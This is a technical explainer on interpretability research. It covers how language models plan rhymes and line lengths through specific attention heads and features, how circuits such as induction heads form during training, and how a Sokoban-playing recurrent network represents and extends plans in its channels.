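The rhyme word comes about eight tokens after a couplet's first line ends, and the model computes each of those tokens in a separate run. At every layer, the program running the model saves the information that attention heads use from each token's state, so heads in later runs can read it. The rhyme can therefore stay stored at one token, and the words in between don't have to pass it along.

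Suppose the rhyme is stored at token $r$. What a head adds to the stream at a later token $t$ is

$$\text{contribution at } t = \alpha_t\, O_hV_h\, x_r$$

The stored state $x_r$ never changes, but the model recalculates the attention weight $\alpha_t$ at each new token, based on which features the text so far has activated. If the copied information would raise the scores of rhyming words by 5 points at full attention, it raises them by 0.1 when the weight is 0.02 and by 3 when the weight is 0.6. The same stored rhyme can therefore have almost no effect on the second word of a line and a large effect on the eighth, without a separate timer.

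### From "stayed" to "laid"

Qwen-3 14B completed "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces how the model produced "laid". At the last word of the first line, "end of line" features and features for the sounds in "-ayed" are active. About halfway through the second line, "near end of line" features activate and cause attention heads to attend back to the end of the first line. The heads copy the "-ayed" features into the second line, where those features stay active until they make "laid" the most likely word. "End of line" features then lead the model to write a full stop and a newline.

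The "end of line" features seem to mark where the rhyme is stored in the first line and to stop the second line. Hanna and Ameisen tested both functions, and the other links, by multiplying the features' normal activity by 5 or −5. They used only couplets that the model had rhymed correctly, so accuracy was 100% when the features were left unchanged.

| Change | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "End of line" × 5 | Second line, after two tokens | The line ends early |
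| "End of line" × −5 | After the second line's rhyme | The line runs on much too long |
| "End of line" × −5 | End of the first line | The model rhymes less than 20% of the time |
| "Near end of line" × 5 | Second line, after three tokens | A rhyme comes more than two tokens early |
| "Near end of line" × −5 | Throughout the second line | The model rhymes less than 20% of the time |

The accuracy figures and the early rhymes come from the models with more than 0.6 billion parameters. With "near end of line" turned up, the models often kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". This fits the proposed circuit, since the features that promote a rhyme never switched off.

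The attribution graph can't show that these features direct attention, because it treats attention as fixed. So the researchers suppressed "near end of line" and found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell the most. They then left the features alone and moved only those heads' attention from the end of the first line to the marker that begins the text, where heads often attend when nothing else is relevant. Rhyming accuracy fell far below 100%, but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features.

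These heads therefore seem to carry much of the information about the rhyme, but either other heads also carry some of it or the features affect the rhyme in some other way as well. Moving the attention of five randomly chosen heads would show how specific the result is to these heads. The evidence for the last link, from the rhyme features to the rhyme, is the steering experiment described earlier.

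### Tracking how much of the line is left

A model needs some estimate of how far along the line it is to activate "near end of line" features at the right moment. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that could provide this estimate. They asked the model for sentences of a set length, such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'".

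The model keeps the target length at the token "-word". When the researchers replaced the state there with one from a prompt asking for a shorter sentence, the final word became much more likely at the shorter length. This worked up to layer 18 and then had almost no effect, which suggests that heads in that layer read the length. Only three heads in that layer wrote anything substantial from "-word" to later tokens. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, one becomes active in the middle, and one peaks just before the end.

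These heads compare a stored length with the current position. As a simplified, invented example, suppose a head represents both as angles, with 9 degrees per word, and measures their match by the cosine of the difference. For a ten-word sentence, the match is

$$\cos\big(9^\circ \times (10 - p)\big)$$

at word $p$. It is 0.31 at the second word, 0.81 at the sixth and 1 at the tenth. The real representations lie on curves in more dimensions, but they also match best when the position equals the target length. The model does count down in a sense, but it works out the remaining distance afresh at each token.

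The model can also infer a length that the instructions don't state. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would be just as long, and it stored that length at the marks that closed the first two. Dunefsky and colleagues changed where the model predicted the third string would end by changing the states at those marks. They also found that the model used the three heads in tasks such as formatting tables and predicting the end of tweets quoted in news articles.

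*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar arrangement to decide where to break lines of fixed width. Certain character sequences can disrupt the model's count of characters. It is not yet known whether Qwen's "near end of line" features depend on heads like these, and unlike a fixed-width line, a line of poetry has no exact target length.

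### Two heads that bring back the sound

In Gemma2 9B, the rhyme reaches the second line largely through two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. Maar and colleagues found them by steering the model at the newline and choosing points in the second line where this strongly changed the next word. For example, when the first line ends in "brick" and the second begins "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally continues with "every trick", but steering it towards "-ain" makes "sun and rain" the more likely continuation.

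They then removed the steering and gave only these two heads the outputs they would have had with it. Let $m$ be the score of the steered continuation's first token minus that of the original one. The share of the steering effect that the heads recover is

$$\frac{m(\text{two heads patched}) - m(\text{unsteered})}{m(\text{steered}) - m(\text{unsteered})}$$

| First word of original / steered continuation | Unsteered | Two heads patched | Steered | Recovered |
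|---|---|---|---|---|
| every / sun | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| in / quite | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| where / bathed | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| day / the | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In the last couplet, the model's original continuation was still more likely after the patch, even though the heads recovered two-thirds of the effect. The researchers picked these four cases because steering had a large effect in them, so the percentages may not be typical. But the measurements concern words such as "sun" and "bathed", which come before the rhyme, so the heads influence the words that lead up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

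Unlike the Qwen heads, these two attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the next word only at certain points, usually late in the line. In this model, the timing of that effect seems to depend less on when the heads attend to the rhyme than on when later layers use it.

MLP layers 30 to 39 turn the information the attention heads retrieve into particular words. Replacing these layers' outputs with those from a steered run recovered almost the whole effect of steering. The MLPs can combine the rhyme with the text so far, which would explain how "-ain" can favour "sun" after "enduring" and a different word elsewhere.

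A simpler task shows more clearly what such heads copy. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for words that rhyme with a given word. One head in layer 12 attends to that word and promotes tokens that sound like it, including some in other scripts. For "clean", one of its top tokens was a Hindi token pronounced "een", so the head seems to copy pronunciation more than spelling or meaning. The model doesn't have to prepare a line in this task, so the result is evidence about how it retrieves a rhyme, not about planning.

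### Five heads that have to change together

Gemma-3-27B has an extra step, described earlier, in which heads copy the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the newline. Ma and Rui replaced the output of each head in layers 27 to 45 at the newline, one head at a time, and no single replacement had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each one attends from the newline to the last word of the first line. The top three put 95% to 99% of their attention on that word.

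Replacing the top one, two or three heads still had almost no effect. Replacing five made the model take the other line's rhyme 46% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the newline's entire state at the best single layer.

An invented example shows how five heads can matter when none seems to matter alone. Suppose the original rhyme starts 9 points ahead of the new one, and each replaced head shifts the balance by 2 points. If these are the only two options, the new rhyme's probability after replacing $k$ heads is

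$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,9 - 2k}}$$

This gives 0.1% for one head, 5% for three and 73% for five. Each head contributes equally, but a test that counts only completed rhymes misses the first few contributions.

Switching off one head can also have little effect because other heads do the same job. In McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, three heads had nearly identical attention patterns. With all three switched off, the model could not write a rhyme as a single token and produced pieces such as "l" and "ush" instead. With any one of them left on, it rhymed normally. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) provides similar evidence from a study of what determines whether code models write a complete function. In two of the three models, patching 19 heads together had 1.4 to 1.5 times the summed effect of patching each head alone, while in the third the combined effect matched the sum.

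Replacing a head's output doesn't show where the head got its information. To isolate the route from the last word through the heads to the newline, Ma and Rui used path patching. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used this method to trace a circuit in GPT-2 small, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed it into a general way of testing where a behaviour is located. Here it takes two runs:

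1. Run the original prompt, but give the last word the state it has in the other prompt. Save what each head then writes at the newline.
2. Run the original prompt again with the last word unchanged, but replace the selected heads' outputs at the newline with the saved ones.

In the second run, the new rhyme could enter only through the selected heads. The same five heads now changed the rhyme 57% of the time, or 90% of the 63% reference rate. Random heads had no effect, and neither did heads chosen for attending to the comma. Replacing MLP outputs at the newline also had no effect, so the transfer depends on attention. Adding more heads didn't help, and with fifteen heads the rate fell to 32%.

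The 90% is imprecise because it comes from the same five pairs of prompts, and its margin of error extends past 100%. The heads' positions do fit the earlier result, since layers 28 and 30 come just before the rhyme starts to depend on the newline. But these heads account for only the first half of the route, from the last word to the newline. The two Gemma2 9B heads are part of the second half, from the end of the first line to the later words, so the complete route hasn't been confirmed in either model.

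### One planning mechanism or several?

The two rhyme heads in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model chooses "a" or "an" to suit its answer to a question. Maar and colleagues found that a head in layer 39 seems particularly important there, followed, as in the rhyme task, by the last MLP layers. They conclude that the two circuits have a similar structure but different components. This is evidence that the model doesn't use the same set of heads for every plan, though it comes from only two tasks in one model.

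Jacopin reports a similar separation in Llama 3.2 1B, but the comparison provides little evidence for or against one. Five heads changed their attention in more than one rhyming prompt, and none of them was among the ten that responded most in a test of factual recall. The model has 512 heads, though, so two random sets of these sizes would have no heads in common about 90% of the time. In addition, the top head for one of the rhyming prompts was also the top head for factual recall.

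Hanna and Ameisen also argue against a single general mechanism for planning. Qwen-3 14B prepares for "accountant" by writing "an" but rarely prepares for a rhyme, which would be surprising if the same circuit handled both. They think models learn to plan task by task, starting with common cases where planning most improves prediction. The successful circuits do share a pattern in which features for a later word activate features for the words that should precede it.

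Separate circuits can still share components. The three countdown heads work on many kinds of text, much as the addition features described earlier work on both sums and journal citations. A model could use these heads to estimate when a line will end and different heads to retrieve its rhyme.

The routes may also become harder to trace as models grow. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's earlier yes-or-no answer influences its later ones. In the smallest instruction-trained models, ten heads carried all of this influence. Ten heads carried 41% to 79% of it in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28% to 40% in models with 70 to 72 billion. The share fell because more heads across more layers read the earlier answer.

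## How do circuits form during training?

A language model starts with random weights, so it has almost none of the circuits described so far. At each step, the training program calculates each weight's gradient, which measures how a small change to that weight would affect the prediction error. It then nudges the weight in the direction that reduces the error. Although each change is small, some circuits seem to appear quite suddenly.

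### Why two links take longer than one

A simple illustration shows how this can happen. Suppose a behaviour needs two links in series, with strengths $a$ and $b$, so that the output is $ab$. The correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

If training takes infinitely small steps (gradient flow), the links change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

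Each link's gradient is proportional to the other link's strength. If both start at 0.01, strengthening either one barely helps, because the other passes on only 1% of the signal. A behaviour that needs just one link doesn't have this problem:

| Time | Output with one link | Output with two links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 64% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 87% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 23% |
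| 5 | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94% |

The single link reaches 10% of the correct output at about time 0.1. The two-link product reaches 10% at 3.5 and 90% at 5.7. Both take 2.2 units of time to go from 10% to 90%, so the two-link circuit rises later but no faster. Before reaching 10%, the product grows about sevenfold per unit of time, but nobody would notice a change from 0.01% to 0.07% in a model's behaviour.

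The wait almost disappears if one link is already strong because the model uses it for something else. With $b$ at 1, the other link grows as a single link would and reaches 10% at a time of about 0.1.

In real training, each link is a matrix rather than a number, many circuits share the same weights, and the usual training methods rescale small gradients, which may help circuits form sooner. But the basic difficulty still applies to any circuit whose parts are useless alone. This includes planning circuits, where storing a rhyme doesn't help until another part of the circuit reads it.

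### Induction heads

The best-known example is the induction circuit, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It continues repeated sequences using two heads, one that records each token's predecessor and a later one that searches those records. Neither head can continue the sequence without the other.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear abruptly early in training, along with a bump in the loss curve and a sudden improvement in the model's use of earlier text. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in large models this happens roughly 1–2% of the way through training.

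*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tested whether this holds in newer models. It examined up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters on each token. The test used sequences of random tokens in which one pair started to repeat. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times the attention that token would get if attention were spread evenly.

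All three models had at least three induction heads within about the first 2% of training. Pythia had them by 6 billion tokens, OLMo by 23 billion and OLMoE by 20 billion, though OLMoE may have had them earlier, because no earlier checkpoint is public. In Pythia's strongest induction head, attention to the correct token rose from 4 times the level expected if attention were spread evenly, at 1.1 billion tokens, to 172 times that level at 6.3 billion. These are neighbouring checkpoints, so they don't show how sudden the rise was.

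Before that, between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, the head's outputs went from varying along about 3 directions to about 27, while its attention still showed no sign of induction. This fits the idea that progress can occur before it shows in behaviour. But the measure detects any kind of specialisation, so it doesn't show that the head was already developing towards induction.

Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that put a large share of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. In Pythia, sinks started to appear at the same checkpoint as induction heads. But in OLMo, half of all heads had become sinks only by 264 billion tokens, and in OLMoE only by 419 billion, about 11 and 21 times later than induction heads. The two therefore shouldn't be treated as a single transition, though this doesn't contradict the original claim about induction heads.

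### The function stays while the heads change

Most of the heads that perform induction at the end of training were not among the first to do so. Xu compared each model's first set of induction heads with its final set and found that only 29–33% of the heads in either set were in both. In OLMo, new heads joined and none left, but in the other two models, strong heads dropped out. The scores of OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 times the even level to 3 and 1 times by the end of training.

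At the checkpoint where Pythia's induction heads first appeared, switching off three that later dropped out lowered accuracy on the random-token test by 10 percentage points. Switching them off at the end of training did no harm, because all three had become attention sinks. OLMoE's two strongest dropouts had instead switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token, which can also help induction. Switching off one of them at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3 points. This is a large drop given that the models' final accuracy on this artificial test was only about 4–5%, but such low accuracy also makes the measurement noisy.

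A search for heads with the right attention pattern can miss some that the circuit needs. A circuit traced at one checkpoint may include heads whose function changes later in training. Each model was trained only once, and another run might well form the circuit from different heads.

Li and Subramani found that in OLMo-2-1B, circuits for different examples of a task shared the most parts in the first 32 billion tokens, less than 1% of training, and fewer afterwards. The model may gradually develop different routes for different examples. But it performed at about chance on these tasks for most of training, so the early circuits may look alike only because the model was processing every prompt in the same general way. Li and Subramani also found it hard to tell whether the circuits mattered for the tasks, because performance was so close to chance.

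### Which features last?

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) tracked features instead of heads in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on four layers at each of seven checkpoints. They treated two features from neighbouring checkpoints as the same if their activity on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature with no match at the previous checkpoint as a birth, and one with no match at the next checkpoint as a death.

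Features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Features that fired on a wide range of text were the most likely to last. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In the larger model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

Some features that seem to die may still be in the model. Retraining an autoencoder on the same model can change more than half its features, and He and colleagues warn that this makes matching features across separate dictionaries error-prone. A narrow feature that fires on only about 100 of the 20,000 tokens could easily lose its match.

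An autoencoder can also stop working well as the model changes. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, even though the model's predictions kept improving. The layer's activity had collapsed into a few dimensions that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct properly.

Stecher and colleagues pay special attention to features that they could follow through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. There were 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one, and 73% and 59% of them, respectively, already existed at step 1,000. About a third were weakly active even before training, when the weights were random. However, the four-checkpoint rule favours features that form early. The researchers also say the pattern is stronger under a stricter definition, since all the features present at every checkpoint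 existed by step 1,000, but this is true by definition because step 1,000 is one of those checkpoints.

The models rely on these features, which is a better reason to care about them. The researchers removed them all at once and compared the damage with the damage from removing similar numbers of other features. Features in one comparison group also fired on most of the tokens that activated many other features, but they didn't last as long. Features in the other group fired about as often but didn't cover other features' tokens in this way.

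| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M (nats) | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad but shorter-lived | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Covering no other features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The difference between the first two rows is clear only in the larger model, since the margins of error overlap in the smaller one. In Pythia-160M, almost all of the effect came from 19 features with unclear labels, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of Chinese text. Removing the 32 features with clearer labels raised the loss by only 0.001 nats.

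It is also hard to predict which features will last. A classifier that used only firing patterns at step 1,000 ranked a future long-lasting feature above another feature about four times out of five. But long-lasting features are rare, and only 4 of the 37 features it ranked highest in the smaller model were long-lasting.

The direction a feature writes to the residual stream takes much longer to settle than the inputs that make it fire. In the finished models, Stecher and colleagues reset the output directions of the long-lasting features to what they were at step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 and 0.61 nats, slightly more than removing the features did. Virtual weights depend on these output directions, so a feature's connections can keep changing long after it has started firing on the right text.

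### Knowing something before saying it

The last step of a language model has to be learned too. The readout matrix has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final state. Whether the model prefers "are" to "is" depends on

$$m = h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

where $h$ is the state and the $w$'s are the two rows. Suppose the state is (1, 0.4) after a plural subject and (−1, 0.4) after a singular one. If the difference between the rows is (0, 0.5), $m$ is 0.2 in both cases, and the model always writes "are". If the difference becomes (2, 0.5), $m$ is 2.2 for the plural and −1.8 for the singular, and the model is right every time. Its accuracy has gone from chance to perfect, yet the state has contained the answer all along.

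He and colleagues found a gap like this in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly from the final state, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Readouts from other points in training, apart from the finished one, did no better on these states, so the information wasn't yet in a form that a normal readout could use. Such a test needs a comparison with the untrained network. On another of their tasks, a probe was already 93% accurate before training, so its success couldn't show that the model had learned anything.

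For predicting ordinary text, though, the readout itself lagged behind the states. Applying the readout from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's states at step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats. At step 512, the same swap lowered it by only 0.15 nats.

To see when the readout changes, He and colleagues fitted one dictionary of features to its rows at 32 checkpoints. Each feature is a direction shared by the rows of a group of tokens, and its length at a checkpoint indicates how strongly it can move those tokens' scores. In all three Pythia models they studied, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. In Pythia-160M, all 35 word categories they tested, such as nouns for animals, were recognisable in the rows by step 1,000.

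This window is close to when induction heads form, so a study that dates a circuit by the model's answers could date the readout instead of the circuit. Xu's dates for induction heads avoid this problem because they come from attention patterns.

The choice of checkpoints can also change the results. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of readout features peaked early and then faded. In a new dictionary fitted to the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. These shares also depended heavily on the dictionary's settings, but 20 of 21 dictionaries gave the same time for the reorganisation. The feature histories from Stecher and colleagues have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, so they can't show the order of events in the period when most features first appeared.

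He et al. tested whether the readout's learning speed affects when abilities appear by training 31-million-parameter models that differed only in that speed. The typical readout feature peaked at step 128 with a slow readout, 64 with a normal one and 32 with a fast one. The early gap between what a probe could detect and what the model predicted was smaller in models with faster readouts.

An answer needs both the right information in the state and a readout that can use it, so these are again two links in series. In the earlier illustration, making one link learn four times as fast cuts the time to reach 10% roughly in half. Early in training, the model with the fast readout had an advantage of 1.20 nats over the normal model, but by the end their losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

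### The order in which parts appear

Larger circuits have more parts that depend on one another. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models learn made-up labels from examples. A prompt might contain several lines like "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo". If it then ends with a new complaint, the model should answer "bar".

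In the models where the researchers traced the circuit, some heads add each sentence's type to the label after it. At the end of the prompt, other heads attend to labels whose sentence type matches the new sentence, and copy those labels. A separate signal, which they call a gate, indicates whether any label has occurred more than once. If none has, the copying heads mostly attend to the first token, and the model often doesn't answer with a label.

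They then checked when the corresponding abilities appear in two OLMo-2 models:

| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a label that has occurred twice | By 21 billion tokens | By 42 billion tokens |
| Holding back when no label repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion tokens |
| Choosing the label by sentence type | Never | By 630 billion tokens |

Gao and Gao say the dependencies between these abilities require this order, because a model can't suppress copying before it can copy. But neither model shows the full sequence. The smaller one never learns the third ability, and the larger one already has the first two at its earliest checkpoint. Each figure is also based on only 30 prompts, and the larger model's accuracy is just 67% when the third ability first appears.

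The heads behind an ability may also change their role. In the finished 7B model, switching off the heads that detect repeated labels has the same kind of effect as in the model where Gao and Gao first traced the circuit. In early versions of the 7B model and in the finished 1B model, switching them off has the opposite effect and makes the model give a label more often when none has repeated. The table is therefore better evidence for the order in which the abilities appeared than for the order in which the parts of one fixed circuit formed.

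### Shaping circuits with training data

Training data can determine whether part of a circuit forms. Gao and Gao trained small transformers with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the labelling task. Each model learned the task abruptly, between steps 8,000 and 30,000, but none developed a gate. Looking up the label always gave the right answer in this data, so a gate to hold the label back would not have improved the models' answers.

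The researchers then made the correct label in the data unpredictable whenever no label had repeated, so looking it up was useless in those cases. Four of five new models learned the task, and all four developed a gate. They preferred the looked-up label by about 9 nats when labels repeated, but only by about 2 when they didn't.

In two of these models, pushing the internal state towards "no label has repeated" cut the preference from about 9 nats to about 1, far more than a random push of the same size did. It had little effect in the other two, so the direction the researchers found is only part of the signal. Because the models differed only in their data, comparing them gives much stronger evidence of a cause than the order of events in one training run.

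Data can also make a circuit form sooner. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) divided a circuit much like induction into three steps: recording each token's predecessor, finding the earlier match, and copying what followed it. In ordinary training, the first step became usable while the second still showed little sign of working, so they looked for training texts that would make the second develop sooner.

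They used MDA, a scoring method that estimates how much each training text affects chosen components, to select the first 1.2 billion tokens of training text for a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The selection started with texts that exercise several steps together, then concentrated on matching. The model then trained normally up to 100 billion tokens. Overall, its training texts were the same as those of a model trained in the ordinary way, but in a different order.

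Matching formed earlier in this model. It needed 82 billion training tokens to pass the validation result that the ordinary model reached at 100 billion, and it was still ahead at the end of training. This comparison leaves out the computing needed to score the texts.

The order of the early texts seems to matter, as well as the choice of texts. Chen and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on the same selected texts in different orders. Starting with the combined texts and then moving to matching worked better than mixing them or reversing the order. It improved predictions on maths and code, but not on web text. Texts also worked better when they were chosen by their effect on a model whose circuit was still forming, rather than on a later model with a working circuit.

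The two-link illustration only partly explains this. It implies that matching should develop quickly once the model records each token's predecessor, but in ordinary training matching lagged behind. One likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't require matching often enough. If only one example in ten needed the behaviour in the illustration, the average gradient would be a tenth as large, and every stage would take ten times as long. Selecting texts that need the missing step would make it develop sooner.

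The lasting advantage could still have other causes, since a model may also learn other useful things from texts that help it learn matching. But a faster readout had a different effect. It gave a model a large head start that had almost disappeared by the end of training.

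## How does planning arise in networks trained to play games?

Researchers can track how planning develops during training more easily in a network that plays a game than in one that writes text. The game's rules fix which moves are possible, and researchers can compare what the network represents with the moves it later makes.

### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, and the player can't pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, and one careless push can make a level impossible, so the player has to consider where a push leads before making it.

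Most of this research uses a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). The network has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times with the same weights, and each run is called a tick. An update to one square depends mainly on that square and its immediate neighbours.

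The network learns by trial and error from a reward, and its design includes no search procedure or model of the game's rules. In a typical setup, it gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

The trained network behaves as if it plans. It solves more levels when it has extra ticks before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. But a large collection of rules of thumb might also work better with more time, so researchers had to look inside the network to check whether it plans.

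### Reading a plan off the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact is one of the four directions or "never".

They trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square. Since most squares are "never", they scored the probes by F1, averaged over the five values. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false predictions. For box pushes, the probe on the second layer scored about 0.93, while a probe given only the contents of the square scored 0.25. Adding the same inputs for the eight surrounding squares raised the scores to 0.95 and 0.52. The network therefore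 stores nearly all of this information about a square at that square.

The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Several routes grow at once over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The routes can also change. In one level, the arrows first show a box being pushed down a corridor to the nearest target. This can't work, because the box would block the corridor and the player couldn't get behind it to push it sideways. A few ticks later, the arrows show a longer route that works.

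The researchers designed the levels in these examples to make plans easy to see, but measurements over 1,000 ordinary episodes support the same general conclusion. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

To test whether the network uses these plans, researchers built levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally takes. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route and an arrow direction at the start of the long one. When they changed the player's route this way, the network took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Random directions of similar size worked about 30% of the time, with very wide variation. When they changed a box's route, the success rates were 56%, 73% and 81% in the three layers,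 against 32%, 31% and 4% for random directions.

Another experiment is more convincing because it made the network play better, which is harder than making it play worse. It used 200 levels in which one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target straight away blocks the corridor. The network solved none of these levels by default, but it solved most of them when given extra computing time. Adding an arrow for the player to enter the corridor, or for the first box to go elsewhere, could also make the network solve levels without the extra time. The effect depended on the layer, and in the second layer the box arrows did no better than random directions.

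### From probes to single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels in a network of the same design hold the plan, so it can be read without a probe. A "box right" channel, for example, has high values on the squares from which the network will push a box to the right. Of the 96 channels, 20 represent box movements in one direction, 10 represent player movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels.

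They tested this division by erasing what channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute their values from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 58%. Doing this to the 37 non-path channels lowered the rate by 11%, compared with 41% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

They also edited the channels to make the network choose a different next move. This worked 86% of the time with the box channels and 83% with probe directions for boxes, a difference within the margin of error. For player movements the gap was large, 53% against 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. (The 53% is low partly because the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.)

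### How one planned move leads to the next

Kernels, which are small grids of fixed weights, connect the channels and determine how activity at one square affects the squares around it. They play the same role as the links between features in a language model, but researchers can read many of the kernels directly from the network's weights.

Some kernels extend a plan in a straight line. If "box right" is active on one square, a forward kernel raises "box right" on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel raises it on the square to the left, where the box would have come from. Other kernels handle turns, so that "right" on one square raises "down" on the square to its right. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning. The network was not given the rules of the game, but these plan extension kernels in effect contain part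 of them.

In a corridor of seven squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, the plan needs "right" to be active on squares 1 to 6. If the network activates "right" on square 1 (because of the box) and square 6 (because of the target) when it first processes the board, the next update adds squares 2 and 5, and the one after that adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. Extending the plan from the box alone would take five updates instead of two. The forward kernel would also activate "right" on the target square, but the channels that mark targets lower the activity there and stop the plan from continuing past it.

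When there are two routes, the network has to choose. Consider four squares, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. The box is on A, the target is on D, and there is open floor all around for the player. The box can go right and then down, through B, or down and then right, through C. Each route consists of two planned moves, and the two first moves compete because both start from A. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each update changes a move's activity by

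$$\text{new} = \text{old} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{other move on the same route}) - (\text{competing move on the same square})$$

with the result kept between −1 and 1. If the downward move from A starts slightly ahead, the activities develop like this:

| Planned move | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from A | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.55 | −1 | −1 |
| Down from B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.275 | −0.225 |
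| Down from A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right from C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first, both routes gain support from their second moves. Then "down" pushes "right" below zero on square A, and the link that had been strengthening the route through B starts to weaken it. Without the last term in the formula, all four moves would reach 1 after three updates, and the network would be left with two plans for the same box.

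Taufeeque and colleagues ran this experiment on the real network, in a level with two equally good routes. Normally, the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

### Giving up on a route

Walls produce negative activity in the path channels, and the plan extension kernels carry it back along the route in the same way. In one large level, a route growing backward from a target goes straight on at a junction, turns, and hits a wall. The negative activity travels back toward the junction, and the route then continues in another direction and reaches the box. When the researchers made the activity at that wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

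They repeated this on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making that square's activity positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves, but only 49% in channels for moves within about the next ten steps. In the channels for nearer moves, negative activity can also come from competition between directions, so backtracking is only part of the explanation.

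Separate channels for near and distant moves also let the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Without this separation, competition would delete one of the two plans. The network keeps the later move in a long-term channel, where it doesn't compete. Once the first box has crossed the square, the inhibition ends and the later move passes to a short-term channel.

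The network also doesn't directly measure how long a route is, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. It usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one.

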